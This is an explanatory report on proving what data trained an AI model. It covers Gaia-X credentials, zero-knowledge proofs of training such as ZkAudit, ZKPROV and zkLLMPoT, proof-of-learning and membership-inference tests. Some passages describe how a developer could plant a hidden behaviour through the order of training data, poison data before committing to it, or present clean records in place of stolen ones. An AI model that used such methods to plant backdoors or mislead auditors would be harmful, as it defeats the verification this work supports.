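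Gaia-X's critics mostly object that it has not given Europe an alternative to American cloud companies. The blogger Bert Hubert calls it harmful and expensive in *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned* (berthub.eu). In *Europe’s big bet on the cloud remains without a data centre*, Soldavini credits it with a robust framework of rules and certifications but notes that it chose not to build infrastructure. Gaia-X replied to Hubert that it had never planned to build a European cloud, and cited its work on data spaces and open-source software. In *Gaia-X Lives*, Ahle, then its chief executive, also denied that the project had failed and argued that it was already showing results.

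The reply is fair, but neither side addresses whether the labels are accurate. An independent check would be far more useful to the hospital than further argument about cloud computing. The checkers could take a sample of labelled services, read the documents behind their declarations and count how many declarations the documents support.

### Who pays for credentials

The provider pays most of the direct costs. It needs a certificate, staff who can manage keys and prepare declarations, and an assessor for the higher levels. Gaia-X tries to limit the expense by accepting certificates that companies already hold. When the provider pays its own assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient. Assessors that Gaia-X itself approves must have a policy against such pressure.

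Keeping credentials current may take more work in the long run. Providers agree to update their credentials whenever the facts change, and the rules change too. Gaia-X aims to revise the Compliance Document every eighteen months, but it published seven releases between April 2024 and May 2026. Providers normally have up to a year to adapt to a revision. The steps above are for the Loire software release, which is incompatible with its predecessor, Tagus. Gaia-X says they will also work for the newest release, Danube. The European Commission's *Looking back at GAIA X Summit 2025* (2025) describes Danube as a shift towards interoperability, governance and AI. Gaia-X also had to remove one standard, the SWIPO code of conduct for switching cloud providers, because SWIPO's secretariat no longer existed.

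If Gaia-X learns of an inaccurate statement that breaks its rules, it marks the provider's signing key or certificate as untrusted. This penalty is severe because it affects everything signed with that key. A collector with one false declaration and twenty honest ones could lose all twenty-one. But Gaia-X has to learn of the error first, and nobody in particular is required to pay for the search.

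The provider pays for these credentials, while the buyer gets most of the benefit. Unless buyers pay more for labelled data, or refuse to buy anything else, a provider has little reason to go beyond the minimum. Public funding has covered part of the cost so far. In El Español's interview *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (October 2026), Ahle said data spaces have to survive once public money runs out. In its slides, Gaia-X gave 2027 as the target for new data spaces to become economically viable, and named Agdatahub, which handled farm data, as a data space that had failed for economic reasons.

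A month after the interview, El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reported that Gaia-X had a new chief executive and that European recovery funds were running out. The association was playing down its founding aim of linking data spaces and planned to spend 2027 putting its technology into production and applying it to AI agents. The hospital may rely on a model for ten years, so it has to consider that the organisations behind a label could change priorities or close. The label's signature would remain valid until the label expired, but there might be nobody left to update the registry or withdraw a label found to be wrong.

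## ZkAudit, proofs about hidden training data and weights

The developer of the X-ray software can sign a statement that it trained the model on the dataset with digest *d*, but neither the signature nor a Gaia-X label proves that it did. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduced ZkAudit, which would let the developer prove which committed data produced the model while keeping the images and the weights secret. The developer could then also prove its answers to questions about them, such as whether the training data include a certain photograph.

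An earlier system, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), could prove each training step of a neural network with 10 million weights in less than a second. But according to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, zkDL lacks softmax, the function most image classifiers use to turn their scores into probabilities. ZkAudit includes softmax, which made it the first system shown to work on modern image models trained in the usual way.

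### From committed data to a proved answer

To use ZkAudit, the developer publishes a separate commitment to each of the 48,210 X-rays, in alphabetical order. Random bits from a public source then determine the order in which training uses the images. This matters because a developer who could choose the order might plant a hidden behaviour in the model without altering any images. If no public source is available, the developer can hash all the commitments together and use the result as random bits. That seems weaker, since a dishonest developer could keep changing the random values inside the commitments until the hash gave a convenient order.

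Training starts from random weights or a public pretrained model. For each batch of images, the developer proves that it applied the rule *w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*; *x*) correctly. The proof covers computing the model's outputs (the forward pass), computing the gradient ∇*L* (the backward pass), and updating the weights. Each step must start with the weights produced by the previous one. At the end, the developer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

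In the second stage, an auditor names a function *F* of the data and the weights. The developer computes *F* and publishes the output with a proof that it is correct. The developer hashes the weights again inside this proof, so it can't substitute another model that would give a better result. Anyone can check the proof later without contacting the developer.

The developer can refuse a function, and would refuse one that outputs the training data. Narrower questions also need care, because the zero-knowledge property protects everything except the answer. An auditor who asked about ten thousand patients one at a time would learn which of them are in the collection. The published commitments also reveal how many images it contains.

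### How a SNARK checks a computation

ZkAudit's proofs are SNARKs, or succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. "Succinct" means the proof is much smaller than the computation and much quicker to check than the computation is to rerun. "Non-interactive" means the prover sends one message and the verifier needn't reply.

To make one, the developer writes the computation into a large grid of whole numbers, in which every intermediate result has its own cell. Public rules specify how the cells must relate. A rule can require two cells to be equal, or the cells in a row to satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, a row that multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results contains *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *z*, and has to satisfy

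*z* − *x*₁*y*₁ − *x*₂*y*₂ = 0

Some operations have no convenient equation. One is ReLU, a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. For such operations, the rule requires the input and output to appear together in a fixed list of correct pairs, called a lookup table.

The verifier never sees the grid. In outline, the developer encodes the columns as polynomials, commits to them, and proves that the required equations hold at a random point the developer could not predict. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at a million points at most. There are more than 2²⁵⁰ points to choose from, so a grid that breaks a rule will almost certainly fail the check.

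The researchers used a version of this method that depends on public parameters computed from a secret number. Anyone who still knew the number could forge proofs. More than 75 participants helped create the parameters, and the method is secure if at least one of them destroyed their share of the secret. A variant without this setup produces larger proofs.

A long training run also gives a cheater more chances, since one forged step would be enough. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a run with millions of steps loses about 25 bits of security. That would leave roughly 100 of the 128 bits that a single proof provides, still far too many for any practical attack to break.

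### Training in whole numbers

Neural networks normally use decimal fractions, but the numbers in a SNARK are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Dividing one by another therefore gives a whole number. If the prime were 11, 7 divided by 4 would be 10 rather than 1.75, because 4 × 10 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 11.

ZkAudit therefore stores each value in fixed-point form, multiplying it by a scale factor and rounding. With a scale factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 4,044. The product of two such numbers is 32,768 times too large, so the software divides it by the scale factor and rounds again.

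Earlier systems for proving a model's predictions used integer division, which drops the remainder, so that 7 divided by 4 gives 1. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number instead. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded correctly, the developer shows that

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*

For *a* = 7 and *c* = 4, the left-hand side is 18, so 18 = 8*b* + *r*. The only solution with *r* within its limits is *b* = 2 and *r* = 2. If the developer claimed that *b* was 1, *r* would have to be 10, which is above the limit. If it claimed that *b* was 3, *r* would have to be −6, which wraps around to an enormous number. Lookup tables enforce the limits on *r*.

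This matters for training because the learning rate *η* is usually small. If *η* is 0.01 and the gradient for some weight is 0.02, the weight should change by 0.0002. With a scale factor of 4,096, that is 0.82 of a unit. Rounding turns it into 1, but integer division turns it into 0, so the weight doesn't change however often the same gradient recurs. A larger scale factor helps, but integer division still makes every change slightly too small, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out.

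Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet with three networks from earlier work. Rounding improved accuracy by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. The comparison measured how well the networks classified images, which is only indirect evidence about training.

Softmax also needed special treatment to avoid large rounding errors. Suppose the correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3 and the scale factor is 1,000. The software computes the exponentials, 500 and 1,000, and their sum, 1,500. Dividing each exponential by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1, which is useless. Dividing the sum by the scale factor first rounds 1.5 up to 2 and gives 250 and 500, both a quarter too low. ZkAudit instead multiplies the exponentials by the scale factor again before dividing by the sum, which gives 333 and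 667. The researchers could not train the models without this improved softmax.

### Accuracy and cost

The researchers fine-tuned versions of MobileNet v2, a small image network, on three datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy with ordinary arithmetic | Accuracy in fixed-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermNet, 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Flowers-102, 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
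| Cars, 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

A small recommender trained on MovieLens (900,188 film ratings from 6,040 users) also matched the error of ordinary training, so whole-number arithmetic reduces accuracy very little. But a model that identifies only 38.5% of skin diseases correctly is too inaccurate for a clinic to use, and the experiments don't show whether the method would work for a model good enough to sell.

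Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 2¹² and 328.3 seconds with 2¹⁵. Each extra bit of precision doubles the size of the lookup tables and nearly doubles the proving time. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds at every precision, and the proof was 9 kilobytes. For the recommender, proving took between 3 and 24 seconds per example.

The researchers carried out the training but did not produce all the proofs for a complete run. They estimated what the proofs would cost on rented computers. Proving the cheapest run that came within 1% of ordinary accuracy would cost $282, or about 220 hours on one machine at $1.286 an hour. They estimated that the next cheapest method would cost at least $26,637. The paper's introduction gives much lower figures, $10 for a recommender and $108 for an image classifier, but these are for individual audits and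 exclude the cost of proving the training.

At 328.3 seconds per image, one pass through the 48,210 X-rays would take 183 days of computing and cost about $5,700. Training usually takes several passes. Once the developer has finished training, it knows the weights before and after every step, so it could spread the work over a hundred machines. A company that sells diagnostic software could probably afford this, if a network as small as MobileNet were good enough.

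### The copyright, censorship and counterfactual audits

In the copyright audit, the provider summarises each training image as a list of numbers and proves that none of the lists is close to the one for the rights holder's image. On the flower dataset this cost $108, or about 10 cents per training image. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report no findings beyond the cost, such as whether the audit would have caught a planted copy. They give the same cost for an audit of demographic balance on the flower dataset, which also measures only cost because flowers have no demographics.

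The censorship audit is for someone who suspects that a recommender is burying an item that deserves a high rank. The provider scores a random sample of items with the committed model and proves what share of them rank below the one in question. A standard formula gives the sample size. For an error of at most *ε*, with a probability *δ* of missing that target, the provider needs

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

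With *δ* = 0.1, this gives 600 samples for an error of five percentage points and 14,979 for one point, the numbers the researchers used. The audits cost $0.42 and $10.59, and the estimates were off by 1.1 and 0.1 points. MovieLens has only 3,706 films, so for a single user it would have been cheaper to score every film and get the exact answer. Sampling makes more sense for a service with millions of items. The test confirmed the estimate is accurate, but it did not include a film that somebody had deliberately pushed down.

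The counterfactual audit measures how the recommendations would differ if the provider had used other data or settings. The provider trains the model twice, proves both runs and compares the results. This cost $8,456 for the film recommender, nearly all of it for the two training runs. Again, the paper reports the price but not what changed in the recommendations. It compares this price with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit for a company in the S&P 500. That comparison is too favorable to ZkAudit, because financial auditors are paid to check a company's records against invoices, bank statements and warehouses, which a SNARK can't do.

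### What the proof does not cover

*ZKBoost* (2026), a newer system for models made of decision trees, precisely defines what a proof of training guarantees. Under this definition, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset *D* and a model *M* = Train(*D*) that match the published commitments. The definition allows any dataset, including one that is stolen, mislabelled or invented.

Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a case of stolen data in which a bank suspects that a financial technology company has trained a model on its customer records. The bank can't show the records to an auditor without breaching its customers' privacy again. In Sharma's design, the bank publishes a commitment to its records. The company must then prove its training steps and, for each record it used, whether that record is in the bank's set. In tests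 with simple regression models on credit-card data, the method identified every record from the bank and produced no false matches. Proving a step took about three seconds, and the membership check added 4.5 milliseconds per record.

The company makes one set of commitments for the training proof and another for the membership check, and nothing in the design forces the two to contain the same data. It could therefore train on stolen records and present clean ones for the check. It could presumably also alter each stolen record slightly, so that none of them matched exactly.

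For the X-rays, the aim would instead be to show that every training image came from the collector. The collector could make the commitments itself and sign the list as part of its credential. ZkAudit's proof would then start from data the collector had signed for. If the developer added ten thousand images from the web, ten thousand commitments would lack the collector's signature. ZkAudit does not include this signing step, but adding it would connect the collector's credential to the weights much more firmly than the developer's word does.

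Like VAMP's signed manifests, ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoned before the commitment, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that a complete audit would need proofs that the provider fetched the data from the right database and prepared it correctly. Even with those proofs, an auditor would still have to trust the source of the data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted system can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained.

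If the developer fine-tunes a public model, the proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it can also miss data used to train the public model. If a photographer's pictures were used only in that earlier training, the copyright audit would not find them, even though they influenced the final weights.

Whether an audit is useful also depends on *F*. A copyright check that compares whole images may miss a cropped or mirrored copy, and the auditor has to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. For the mislabelled X-rays, an auditor could ask for the number of images labelled "healthy adult" that a second model classifies as children. That count could have exposed the 900 bad images, but only if someone had already thought to check for this error.

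ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), which a competitor might find valuable. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework that keeps the architecture private too.

A proof of training does not show which model the developer runs on its servers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats proving this as a separate task, called verifiable inference, in which the developer proves that each answer came from the committed model.

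### Replaying the training or hiring an auditor

The simplest alternative is to let an inspector repeat the training. This checks the same claim with a tiny fraction of the computation, but it reveals the data and the weights to the inspector. If the developer trained with whole-number arithmetic, as ZkAudit requires, the small numerical differences between machines would disappear, and the inspector would only need to compare two digests.

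Several parties can also compute jointly on data that none of them sees in full, but this takes a great deal of communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer network this way, with protection against cheating participants, could require sending 5 petabytes of data at a cost of $450,000.

The ZkAudit paper also argues that using a trusted third party is rarely practical. An auditor would need access to trade secrets, expert knowledge of machine learning and very good security, and both sides would have to accept the choice. But the paper's own comparison with financial audits weakens this argument, since every company in the S&P 500 trusts an outside firm with its confidential accounts. A human auditor can also do things that no function *F* can, such as visiting a clinic, reading the consent forms and noticing a problem nobody had asked about. ZkAudit is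 better for questions that a computer can answer, especially when many people want to ask them and don't trust the same auditor. The two could work well together, with the auditor inspecting the data before the developer commits to it.

### Faster proofs of training

ZkAudit produces a separate proof for each training step. For one pass through the X-rays, taken one at a time, the hospital would have to download 435 megabytes of proofs and spend about eight minutes checking them. This is manageable, but both the download size and the checking time grow with the length of the training.

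Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), removes this growth. Each new proof also covers the earlier ones, so a verifier can check the whole run by checking only the last proof. The first version of the paper reported 22 minutes of proving per step on a batch of 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of 882 seconds, or about 55 seconds per image.

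*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) combines proofs in a similar way for recurrent networks, which process text or other sequences one element at a time.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 47.5–328.3 s for one image | 9 kB per step | 10 ms per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 882 s for 16 images | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 130 ms |
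| SUMMER | Text network, 12 million weights | 70.1 s | 165 kB for the whole run | 20 ms |

These times can't be compared directly, because the models, data and computers differ. *zkDL* looks far faster than the others, taking less than a second for a batch of 64 images, but those images were tiny and the system ran on a graphics processor. Still, proving is clearly getting faster, and ZkAudit's speeds are now out of date. Its researchers expected to cut costs at least tenfold by combining repeated steps, but they had not built this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that newer systems can prove a single fine-tuning step for a language model in 17 to 249 seconds.

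In the one case where Xia and colleagues give a ratio, proving is still about a thousand times slower than the training step. They attribute this slowness to several causes. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while the chips that train models are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result, which takes far more memory than the model does.

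Because ZkAudit converts the computation to whole numbers, a company that trains a model in the normal way on graphics processors can't use it to prove that run afterwards. The fixed-point version is a slightly different computation and ends with different weights, so the company has to train in fixed-point from the beginning and sell that model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, consider this unacceptable for the largest models. They propose to prove randomly chosen parts of the original computation during training, with the processor's own rounding. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of the proofs themselves, and that a working prototype is about three years away.

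## Provenance proofs for large language models

The image network in ZkAudit's tests had 3.5 million weights. Language models have billions, so proving every step of their training is correspondingly harder, even when the training only slightly adjusts an existing model.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves fine-tuning done with LoRA and measures the computing resources this takes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If a matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows. Training then changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

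Proving one fine-tuning step on a single example took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the slowest of the larger ones. Without a proof, the smallest model takes 0.89 seconds per step. Liao and colleagues describe their system as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but the smallest model's times give a factor of 137, or 312 with the 156 seconds for committing to the weights included.

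Suppose the hospital's contractor fine-tunes a model of this size on 20,000 old radiology reports in three passes, one report per step. The training takes about 15 hours. Generating the proofs takes 85 days, and the hospital needs another 31 hours to check them. Proving the original training of the base model is not feasible for now. If proving costs 137 times as much as training, a $10 million training run would cost more than $1 billion to prove.

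Researchers have therefore looked for something less than a full history that is still worth proving. ZKPROV, Verifiable Fine-Tuning and zkLLMPoT each prove something different, and their names and abstracts can suggest that they prove more than they do.

### ZKPROV, from a signed dataset to an answer

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) joins a dataset credential directly to a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose the contractor also offers its model to a clinic in another town. The clinic is not allowed to see the hospital's reports, but it wants evidence that the model was trained on them. In ZKPROV's terms, the hospital is the authority, the contractor is the provider and a doctor at the clinic is the user.

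The hospital first hashes its reports into a tree, whose top hash identifies the whole dataset. It then combines this hash with identifiers and a few attributes, such as "cancer" or "age 65+", to form metadata *m*, which it signs. The signed metadata works as a credential, although it isn't in a credential format. The contractor receives the reports, the metadata and the signature.

The contractor checks the signature and fine-tunes the base model. For each layer, it subtracts the old weights *W*₀ from the new weights *W*:

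Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀

It then commits to the metadata, the signature, the base weights and the differences. Next, it hashes the random values inside the first two commitments to get a list of unpredictable numbers *v*, one for each weight in the layer, and computes

*B* = Δ*W*₁*v*₁ + Δ*W*₂*v*₂ + … + Δ*W*ₙ*v*ₙ

*B* is a short fingerprint of the layer's changes, and the contractor also commits to it. When the doctor asks a question, the contractor sends the model's answer, together with a single hash of the question, the answer and the commitment to *m*.

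The contractor proves four things: that the hospital's signature on the hidden metadata is valid, that it computed every *B* correctly, that every Δ*W* is the difference between two sets of weights, and that the final hash is correct. The last of these stops the contractor from reusing the proof for another question.

### Whether the model learned from the signed dataset

Namazi and colleagues promise a statistical guarantee that only training on the signed dataset could have produced the model's weights. None of the four parts shows this. The proof includes neither the reports nor the fine-tuning.

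A layer with three weights shows the problem. If training on the reports changes the weights by (3, −1, 2) and *v* is (5, 4, 1), *B* is 15 − 4 + 2 = 13. If the contractor instead trains on posts from a web forum and the weights change by (1, 0, 7), *B* is 12. The contractor commits to 12, attaches the hospital's signed metadata as before, and all four parts of the proof are valid. Any two models of the same shape have a difference, so proving that Δ*W* is the difference between two models does not show what data produced it.

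The paper can still include a proof of soundness because of how it formally defines a forgery. Under that definition, a cheating provider succeeds only if it passes the checks with metadata that the authority never signed. Using properly signed metadata with the wrong model doesn't count as a forgery.

Similarly, the contractor proves only that it hashed this answer, not that the model produced it, so an employee could have typed it. The proof also doesn't cover the step in which the provider picks the most relevant dataset for the question.

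ZKPROV proves that the contractor holds metadata signed by the hospital without revealing the metadata, much as a BBS proof would. An outsider that had never dealt with the hospital could not produce such a proof. But the proof shows only access to a credential for the dataset, so the clinic has to assume that the model was trained on that dataset and that each answer came from that model. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with Kaizen to prove the training and with another system to prove each answer. This would remove both assumptions, but it would also bring back most of the computation that ZKPROV was meant to avoid.

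The reported proving and checking times are very short. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 800 biomedical questions and made the proofs on a MacBook Air. For 8, 16 and 32 layers, proving took 0.84, 1.13 and 1.45 seconds, and checking took between 0.43 and 1.06 seconds. However, the paper gives the same times for a different experiment, in which the number of layers stays at 8 and the number of datasets rises from one to three. Its comparison with other systems lists ZKPROV's proving time as 122 seconds, without explaining the difference. Someone would need to repeat the measurements before a buyer could rely on them.

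### Verifiable Fine-Tuning and its data manifest

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) does include the training in the proof. The provider proves that a declared training program, applied to examples from a committed dataset, turned a public starting model into the released one. Like VeriLoRA, the system covers only the small LoRA matrices and treats the rest of the model as fixed.

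The provider commits to each training example by putting it in a hash tree with its source, its licence, a digest of the code that prepared it, and a policy tag such as "medical". A manifest specifies the acceptable licences, the training settings, how the software picks examples, and how many examples of each kind one pass may use. The provider publishes digests of the manifest, the dataset and the starting model before training begins, so it can't adjust them to fit the result.

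The provider can publish the random seed used to choose examples, which lets anyone recompute every batch. Alternatively, it can keep the choice secret and prove only that each example belongs to the committed dataset and that the totals stay within the limits. Secrecy added about 6% to the proving time. Akgül and colleagues trained a program to guess from the proofs which examples were in a batch, and it did no better than chance.

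Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove on a server with several graphics processors when the LoRA matrices had rank 8, as in the 4,096-column example, and 31.2 seconds when they had rank 16. These figures are for texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Doubling the length at rank 8 raised the time to 40 seconds. The system folds all the steps into one final proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in 0.18 seconds. The simplified arithmetic raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

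If these speeds applied to the contractor's model, batches of 64 would cut the proving time for its 60,000 training examples from 85 days to under five hours. But the paper doesn't name the base model or give its number of weights, so readers can't tell whether they would apply. The reported run is also hard to reconstruct, because one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, while the paper describes passes of 10,000 steps.

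The proof also allows each weight to differ slightly from the exact result at every step, to account for rounding. Akgül and colleagues report that attempts to exploit this tolerance failed. However, the tolerance doesn't limit the total error across steps, so someone could still cheat by pushing a weight in the same direction ten thousand times.

If the system works as described, it would fill a gap in the chain of signed records for the hospital's model. IBM's signature covers the Granite weights with digest *e*₁, but the contractor could previously only sign a statement that training on the committed reports led from *e*₁ to *e*₂. With this system, the contractor could prove it. The licence and policy tags would still be unproven claims, so a copyrighted textbook tagged "public domain" would pass every check.

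### zkLLMPoT, a proof about the finished model

zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, leaves the training out altogether. The name stands for a proof of training, but Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model does on an auditor's test.

The main safeguard is the order of the steps, which prevents the contractor from seeing the test texts in time to train the model on them. Suppose the hospital acts as auditor. It first announces how it will score the model and which scores it will accept. The contractor then commits to the weights. The hospital reveals its test texts, such as reports written last week, only after that commitment. The contractor runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the score it reports.

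The usual score is the loss on the next token. For each token in the test, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually follows, and the loss is the sum

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Dividing the total loss by *n* gives the average loss, and the exponential of that is the perplexity. An average loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing each token from about seven equally likely ones. The hospital could choose a different score, such as the difference in loss between reports on men and reports on women.

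Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. The tests used sequences of 512 tokens, roughly a page of text. These benchmarks cover only the model's main operations, so a complete audit could take longer. The proof applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy may behave slightly differently from the original.

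The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, because the statement contains only the weights, the test texts and the score. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show how the model was trained. If one contractor trained on properly licensed reports and another on stolen ones, both could prove an excellent score, and the stolen reports might even raise it. If the hospital takes its test texts from a public collection, the contractor may also have trained on them already, even though it can't adapt the model after seeing the test.

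| System | What a valid proof establishes | What the verifier still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| ZKPROV | The provider has metadata signed by the authority, and its commitments and hashes are consistent | That training used the dataset and that the model gave the answer |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | The declared program, run on committed examples, led from the starting model to the released one, within a tolerance | That the labels on the data are right and the starting model is acceptable |
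| zkLLMPoT | The committed weights get the stated score on the auditor's texts | Everything about the training |

### Checking a training record without zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier who may see the data and the weights can use methods that need less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any protocol in which a developer convinces a verifier of which data produced a model. The paper's own protocol works with the way most developers already train large models.

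In one part of their method, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit to a random seed before training. The seed generates the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer who could pick these numbers freely might steer the run towards a model it had already made in some other way.

Another part uses the fact that models briefly do unusually well on examples they have just seen. If the contractor trained on a certain report between two saved versions of the model, as it claims, the loss on that report should drop more sharply than the loss on similar unseen reports, and the difference should fade as training continues. If there is no sharper drop, the contractor probably didn't use the report at that point. In the researchers' experiments, their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on an earlier approach called proof-of-learning.

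In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. The verifier starts from one saved version, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the results. The verifier can check a sample of intervals rather than repeat the whole run.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, would use this method to check that a developer trained only on the trust's data. It also points out that the developer could first train on a private collection and present the result as its starting point, and every later interval would still pass verification. Fixing the seed in advance prevents this for a model trained from scratch, because the verifier can recompute the random starting weights. It doesn't help with a fine-tuned model, which starts from weights someone else has already trained.

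These protocols require developers to open their training records, which many would refuse to do for commercial reasons. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't apply when the developer can't know all the data before training. This rules out reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own training data during training. The restriction is serious because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of making a language model.

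### Statistical tests on a finished model

An author who suspects that a model was trained on their book usually has no training record to inspect. A common approach is membership inference, which looks for signs in the model's behaviour that a text was in its training data. The usual sign is a low loss on the text, which zkLLMPoT could prove without revealing the model's weights.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this evidence is statistically unsound. To convince a court, the book's author would have to show that the test rarely flags a model that wasn't trained on the book. That requires knowing how models trained without the book behave. But the author doesn't know what else was in the training data and can't afford to retrain the model without the book.

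Substitutes for that comparison are unreliable. A model may predict a famous novel well because it was trained on hundreds of reviews that quote it. The author could compare the novel with books that appeared after training ended, but newer books differ in subject and vocabulary, and the model may predict them less well for that reason alone.

Zhang and colleagues propose three sounder kinds of evidence. One is a canary, a piece of text that the owner plants in the data to detect whether a model was trained on it. Suppose an author picks one of a million serial numbers at random and prints it in a sentence in the online edition. After the model's release, the author measures its loss on that sentence with each of the million numbers. If the model never saw the real number, the chance that it gives one of the ten lowest losses is 1 in 100,000. The author can calculate this false-positive rate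 without retraining the model.

An author can also watermark a whole text, for example by choosing at random between equivalent wordings in many places and later testing whether the model assigns higher probability to the chosen ones. The third kind of evidence is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a passage too long and specific to be a coincidence. Canaries and watermarks help only if the owner added them before the developer collected the text, but extraction also works for old books. Extraction proves that the model learned the words but not where the developer found them, because the passage may have come from a copy or a long quotation on another site.

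All three methods can show that a developer used a text. A negative result may mean that the developer did not use the text, that the developer removed the canary, or that the model did not memorise the text.

### When different data lead to the same weights

Even a complete set of weights may not prove which data a model was trained on. For example, a model with a single weight that learns the average of its training numbers would end up with a weight of 3 from either {2, 4} or {1, 5}, so the weight doesn't show whether the developer used the number 4. Language models have billions of weights, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely. But each training step also averages over a batch of examples and rounds the result, so different batches can produce the same step, and a formal proof has to hold even against a developer who deliberately looks for a match.

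This limits what a proof of training can establish about the past. A proof that dataset *D* leads to weights *W* shows that *D* could have produced *W*, but not that the developer never ran anything else. Akgül and colleagues have the provider commit to its data before training, because tests on a finished model are too weak to reconstruct what happened.

Proving that a developer did not use a dataset is harder still. The best available argument would be a proof of the whole training run, from random starting weights fixed in advance, on a committed *D* that doesn't contain the dataset. The final weights would then depend only on *D*, the code and the seed. But the excluded dataset could still have influenced them indirectly, for example if the developer trained a trial model on it and used that model to choose web pages for *D*.

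### A claim that no copyrighted books were used

Suppose a developer issues a credential stating that a language model was trained without copyrighted books. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists verifying such an exclusion as an unsolved problem, and the claim raises nearly every difficulty described above.

The proof would have to cover all training from the random starting weights, so a contractor that fine-tunes Granite couldn't make the claim on its own. IBM would have to prove Granite's original training too, which would take more computation than anyone could manage today. The developer would also need a list of the books and a rule for what counts as a match. A search for identical passages would miss translations, close paraphrases, and text written by another language model that had learned from the books.

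The word "copyrighted" is also imprecise. Copyright covers most recent books, including many whose authors let anyone use them, so the developer probably means books used without permission. No computation on the text can establish permission, so the developer would have to rely on licence records. The Data Provenance Initiative found that licence records on popular hosting sites were often missing or wrong.

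A single canary or a long extracted passage could be enough to refute the claim, but no test on the finished model could confirm it. The hospital should therefore treat the claim as a signed promise rather than a proof, though that promise may be valuable in a later dispute.

A narrower claim would be more useful, such as "We trained the model with digest *e* on the texts in commitment *c*. None of them shares a run of 50 words with any of the 200,000 books on list *K*." For a dataset of moderate size, the developer could prove the second sentence without revealing the texts, and rights holders could check whether their books were on the list. Readers would have to trust the developer on the first sentence unless a proof of training or attested hardware supported it.

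## Certificates of accuracy and fairness for hidden models

A regulator may care more about how well a model works than about where it came from. Suppose the regulator asks the insurer to show that its secret claims model is accurate and treats men and women fairly. If the insurer only signed a statement, the regulator would have to take its word. With a zero-knowledge proof, the insurer can commit to the model's weights and prove a fact about how they behave, but it is hard to choose a fact that would be useful to the next customer.

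### FairProof and individual fairness

Fairness has many definitions, and each proof covers only one. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses local individual fairness, which means that similar people get the same decision. The system gives each customer a personal certificate.

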